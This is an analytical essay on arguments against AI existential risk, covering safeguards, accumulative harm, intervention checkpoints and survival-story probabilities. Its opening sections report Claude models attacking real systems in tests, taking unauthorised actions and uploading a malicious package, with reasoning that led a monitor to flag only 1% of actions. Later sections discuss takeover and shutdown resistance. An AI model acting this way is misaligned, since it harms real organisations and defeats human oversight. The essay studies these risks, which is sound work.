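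By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further tests pointed to two faults in the models, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning (explaining away evidence that the systems were real) and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated. When researchers reran it with clearer signs that this was false, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, though reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

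A defender of premise 1 can say that there would have been no incidents without the misconfiguration, and Anthropic agrees. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions. If human failings were to blame there, they were failings in how people trained the model. Anthropic had left out some exercises meant to teach Mythos 5 to respect limits, partly because staff found the version without them more usable, and it now calls this a mistake. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks. So premise 1 can still be defended, but only on the broad reading, where correcting the human failing means learning how to train a model that behaves well.

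Some evidence supports premise 2. Anthropic now asks testers to check that their systems are sealed, to state what is off limits and to monitor the models in real time, and its new blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a safeguard against human error can fail because of the fault in the model that it is supposed to catch. Another monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made the activity look like a harmless simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

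Defenders of premise 5 can fairly point out that the models stuck to their assigned tasks and didn't coordinate or hide what they did, and that Anthropic learned all this from real accidents, without having to imagine a superintelligence. None of the incidents came close to causing extinction. But some of the human errors were visible only to people who had studied how models go wrong. For example, Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording looks harmless until one has seen a model use it to explain away the evidence in front of it. This supports the paper's point that we may need to study AI misbehaviour to know which human failings matter. Anthropic concludes that aligning extremely powerful models will take "continued research as well as operational excellence". It is assessing its own product,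 but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

### Ordinary safeguards without the first premise

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend ordinary safeguards without claiming that every AI risk depends on a human failing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they point out that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. They think the same approach can work for AI, one sector at a time, although they exclude military uses from their analysis.

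Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse "downstream" of the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. The same defences would give some protection against a misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten anyone's survival.

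The triviality dilemma doesn't apply to this position, because a good filter works whether or not a human failing caused the attack. The reply that we get only one chance does apply, but Narayanan and Kapoor would say that gradual adoption gives us many. The Claude incidents count against this answer, since the models reached real systems during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them. The downstream defences had mixed results. In less than an hour, a public software repository automatically removed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but 15 systems had already installed it. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

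Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting such risks aside, and the asteroid example supports the objection, because astronomers settled the question by taking better measurements.

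In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason not to pursue every approach at once. They argue that restricting access to advanced models would gain a few months at most and would tend to grow into government control over what people may publish and research. This partly answers the demand for evidence that the drawbacks of doing both are too great, but it applies only to restrictions, and they support legal protection for safety research. They also concede that the US government has done little to build the resilience they recommend, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Premise 2 has the same problem, because we may know which collective failing to correct and still not correct it.

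### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops something close to Boudreaux's slow disaster. In the usual "decisive" picture, an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI build up and interact, weakening society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

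The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. If people stopped trusting official information, for example, it would be harder to respond to an attack on the grid.

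This thought experiment shows how a collapse could happen without showing that one is likely. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The hardest step to support is from a terrible crisis to a permanent one, since societies have recovered from many disasters. Because Swoboda and colleagues count only extinction as existential, a collapse that people survived would be outside their paper's scope.

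Their replies mostly don't apply to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, so the point about having a single chance to get superintelligence right is irrelevant, and studying AI takeover would do little to stop misinformation from eroding trust. Hinton has said that Gebru's concerns about AI aren't "existentially serious" in the way that takeover is, but if Kasirzadeh is right, some of them may be. That is a reason to spend more on reducing present harms, but it doesn't support premise 5, because the possibility of a slow collapse doesn't make a sudden takeover less likely.

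## The argument that people will have chances to intervene

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker admits that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off. Swoboda and colleagues quote his solution: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which extends this advice, even if superintelligence is possible and could have goals that conflict with ours, it would have to get through a series of stages before it could kill everyone, and people could stop it at any of them.

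*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the case at greater length. It argues that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI can't do any of these on its own. AI doesn't compete with us for energy and chips, because we supply them. A superintelligence would realise that it depends on us and try to keep us alive, at least until machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. An AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control.

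Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, was blunter at a conference in Stockholm in 2016. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* quotes him as asking, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use. By December 2024 he was also worried about the machines themselves and was urging people to prepare to intervene. He told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Fortune, 2024). Asked whether such a system might resist, he answered that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", according to Futurism.

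### Three premises and five checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. A superintelligent AI that threatens humanity could come about only by passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include:
   - building a superintelligence, or not building one
   - giving up control over the resources it needs
   - developing a fully automated economy
   - giving it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons
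   - shutting it down if it begins to pose a threat.
3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to prevent or mitigate the existential risk.

The conclusion is that people are able to prevent existential threats from superintelligence by making appropriate decisions at these points.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the third premise, because the premise is about being able to "prevent or mitigate" a disaster, while the conclusion is only about being able to "prevent" it. People could have five chances to make a disaster slightly less likely and still be unable to prevent it. This small gap is easy to fix, because the argument needs only one checkpoint at which people could prevent the disaster outright, and deciding not to build a superintelligence is obviously one.

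### After superintelligence

"Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk" places the other four checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence and argues that people can't rely on any of them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers planning and persuasion as well as calculation. An AI that greatly exceeded people at these could make its own money, win people over and break into computer systems, so it wouldn't need our permission to acquire resources or weapons. It would also prepare for attempts to shut it down. By then, power grids and banks might depend on it so heavily that turning it off would do great damage.

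Richards and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, an AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task, and then list things it would need from us. It is fair to reply that getting those things from people is a cognitive task too, so the AI would probably be better at it than we are. The claim that we can't outwit a superintelligence does seem to follow from defining it as better than us at practically everything, but the critics accepted that definition themselves.

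The definition doesn't include power over the physical world. A machine that makes a fortune on the stock market still has to pay people to build its chip factories. Swoboda and colleagues give good reasons to think that it could do without people's informed consent, but it would need their labour until robots could replace them. That gives it a reason to keep people alive, so human labour is a better safeguard against extinction than Swoboda and colleagues allow. It is a poor safeguard against disempowerment, because needing people's labour doesn't give the machine a reason to leave them in charge.

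Dividing the checkpoints into before and after also leaves out the time in between. AI may become far better than people at some things while still worse at others. During that period, governments could decide about automated factories and weapons while the systems can't yet outmanoeuvre them. How long the period lasts depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's doubts about growth rates are relevant here. The period might not be safe. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs with roughly human abilities, in control of much of the economy and many weapons, could threaten humanity without any superintelligence.

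### Before superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate so that nobody builds it.

Swoboda et al. doubt that people will reliably recognise the danger. Large models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict. Developers understand little of how the models work, and the tools for looking inside them sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Experts will therefore find it hard to agree that a particular new model is an existential risk, and companies that make money from AI have a reason to play down the danger.

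The main evidence about cooperation in "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk" is the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" No laboratory paused, and companies went on to release more powerful models, some with internet access. The paper argues that if companies can't agree to stop while the profits are still small, we have no good reason to expect them to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest.

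But the companies may have ignored the letter because they didn't think the next models would be dangerous, and they were right, at least about extinction. Their refusal in 2023, when the danger was speculative, is weaker evidence of what they would do if they were frightened.

### Being able to stop and actually stopping

The argument concludes only that people *can* prevent a disaster, while the paper's replies about the first checkpoint mostly show that they might not. Someone who accepts the conclusion can also agree that companies are reckless and governments are slow, because people who are able to prevent a disaster may still fail to do so.

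One can defend the paper by saying that ability requires knowledge. Anyone can physically turn a safe's dial to the right numbers, but this is no use to somebody who doesn't know them. If nobody can tell which model is dangerous, or if every laboratory would stop only when all the others did, then humanity lacks the kind of ability that matters. The conclusion that people will be able to intervene is true in the weaker, physical sense, but that gives us no reason to worry less.

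To do that, the argument also needs the premise that people will probably use their chances in time. Richards and colleagues come closer to stating this premise than the reconstruction does. They describe the checkpoints as "red flags" that would show when the risk had become pressing, and they say we will know in advance when this is happening. Their own conclusion is that some research on extinction should continue, but that the risk shouldn't have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, just as governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is unlikely.

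This argument depends on there being a warning, and on someone watching for it and knowing how to respond. Swoboda and colleagues observe that people who worry about existential risk already believe there will be checkpoints, and that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development was an attempt to use one. People may be able to intervene in time only because some of them take the danger seriously. If so, the argument is a bad reason for those people to stop taking it seriously.

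Richards and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers can't really believe in the danger, or they would want to halt all research. This doesn't follow, because researchers can believe AI is dangerous and keep working because they think that quitting on their own would achieve nothing.

### Recognition and cooperation in 2026

Cappelen and colleagues identify three obstacles to banning AI systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. People don't agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies are tempted by the benefits, and each developer gains from racing ahead while everyone shares the risk. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in an April 2024 interview, "We don't have clear and present danger."

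Amodei no longer talks like that. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a global slowdown, independent safety auditors and international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should be slower. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. This change from 2023 counts against the paper's pessimism about recognition.

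It is much less clear that they have cooperated. Four days later ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies can slow down and still release new models, so this doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, but it isn't a pause. Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. That makes sense if stopping alone only gives a competitor the lead, but it removed one of the few checkpoints a company had set for itself.

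The paper's evidence about cooperation covers only voluntary restraint, but governments can also intervene without companies' agreement. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were off the market from 12 June to 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October described the arrangements that had developed by then as a de facto licensing system. However, the government acted after Anthropic had built the models, the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and laboratories in other countries could carry on as before.

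Measurement has become a problem too. In November 2026, the evaluator METR published a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. One response is to stop whenever nobody can rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than wait for proof. But this would produce more false alarms, each of which would cost companies money and make the next agreement harder to reach. Schmidt's confidence that humans would notice also looks less justified after the Claude incidents, which some victims did not notice.

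Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade people to intervene where arguments can't. It would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to fix by adjusting that system. They expect people to be tempted to blame human error instead. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 was small by this standard, and critics could blame it on missing safeguards. Even great harm doesn't guarantee a ban. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, yet governments have not systematically banned the devices that cause it.

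### What it would take to kill everyone

A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove it.

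- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible route to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered pandemics.** They couldn't say whether extinction was likely but couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
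- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Mass production of extremely strong greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, so this is a true extinction threat. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it.

In all three cases, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

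This supports part of the Checkpoints argument. Extinction would be hard to cause, would take many steps, and wouldn't happen by accident in these scenarios. The fourth requirement is close to Richards and colleagues' point about AI's dependence on us. But a requirement is a checkpoint only if people can notice when an AI is about to meet it, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to. The team examined only three known methods, so a believer in superintelligence will say that it might find another.

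Vermeer doesn't want to shut AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. I find the first three the most useful checkpoints in this discussion because they don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous AI in time, and they would also protect us from harm caused by people.

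### How much protection several chances give

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on the argument. They describe four "survival stories". In the first, science never produces extremely powerful AI. In the second, humanity bans it. In the third, such AI arrives but has no goal that leads it to destroy us (alignment), and in the fourth we reliably detect and disable the systems that do (oversight). Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If p₁ is the chance that the first succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first has failed, and so on, then

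P(doom) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

They work through several sets of guesses:

| View | Science stalls | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

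They conclude that the risk of "doom" is significant, at least 5% on fairly conservative guesses, and that dismissing it would require unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. Their definition of "doom" also includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, and it covers a few thousand years, so the figure isn't an estimate of the risk that Swoboda and colleagues discuss.

Having several chances to intervene is reassuring because four safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working leave only a 6.25% risk, as the table shows. But we can't judge the risk well from the number of safeguards unless we know how independent they are. Each later percentage applies only if the earlier safeguards have failed, and they may have failed for a reason that affects the rest. For example, if companies ignore one checkpoint because they are racing each other, they will probably ignore the next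 one for the same reason. Suppose the first safeguard has a 50% chance of working, but if it fails, each of the other three has only a 10% chance. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%.

In *Defending Alignment*, a published reply, Svarc objects to the case against the third survival story. AI systems may well have goals that conflict with ours, but nation-states also have conflicting goals, and conflict between strong and weak parties doesn't usually end in destruction. Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks an AI might want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. To show that AIs would destroy us, one would have to argue that, for a wide range of goals, seizing power is their best option even if it destroys humanity.

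Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept much of this but reply that they meant only to argue that alignment is less likely. They add that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only when each side can hurt the other, and people may be unable to deter a superintelligence. They also accept a point from another critic, Leonard Dung, that humanity might survive in a way not on their list, for instance if well-behaved AIs restrain dangerous ones. Their method therefore gives an upper bound on the risk for any given set of guesses, though they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much.

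### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter that gave four arguments for scepticism. The first was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow into omniscience. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

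In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He cited studies that find a general factor of cognitive ability in animals, and said that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and at forecasting. He also pointed out that in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures, which they later did, and that in 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

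People can follow the advice not to build a dangerous computer only if they can tell roughly what the next computer will be able to do, and Pinker, an expert on the mind, misjudged the next generation of models more than once. But his point about experiments is good, and it supports the Checkpoints argument better than his original advice does. However clever a machine is, it may have to try things out in the world before it can carry out a plan, which takes time and could give people a chance to notice. We can't tell from steady progress between GPT models how much a superintelligence could do without such trials.

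Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered at length on 23 November. He opened with the passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI exterminates humanity, and noted that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping us out between one in five and one in three. He also teased Alexander that 2027, the year its authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the extermination in mid-2030, so even if the scenario were right, people would have more than three years left to stop it.
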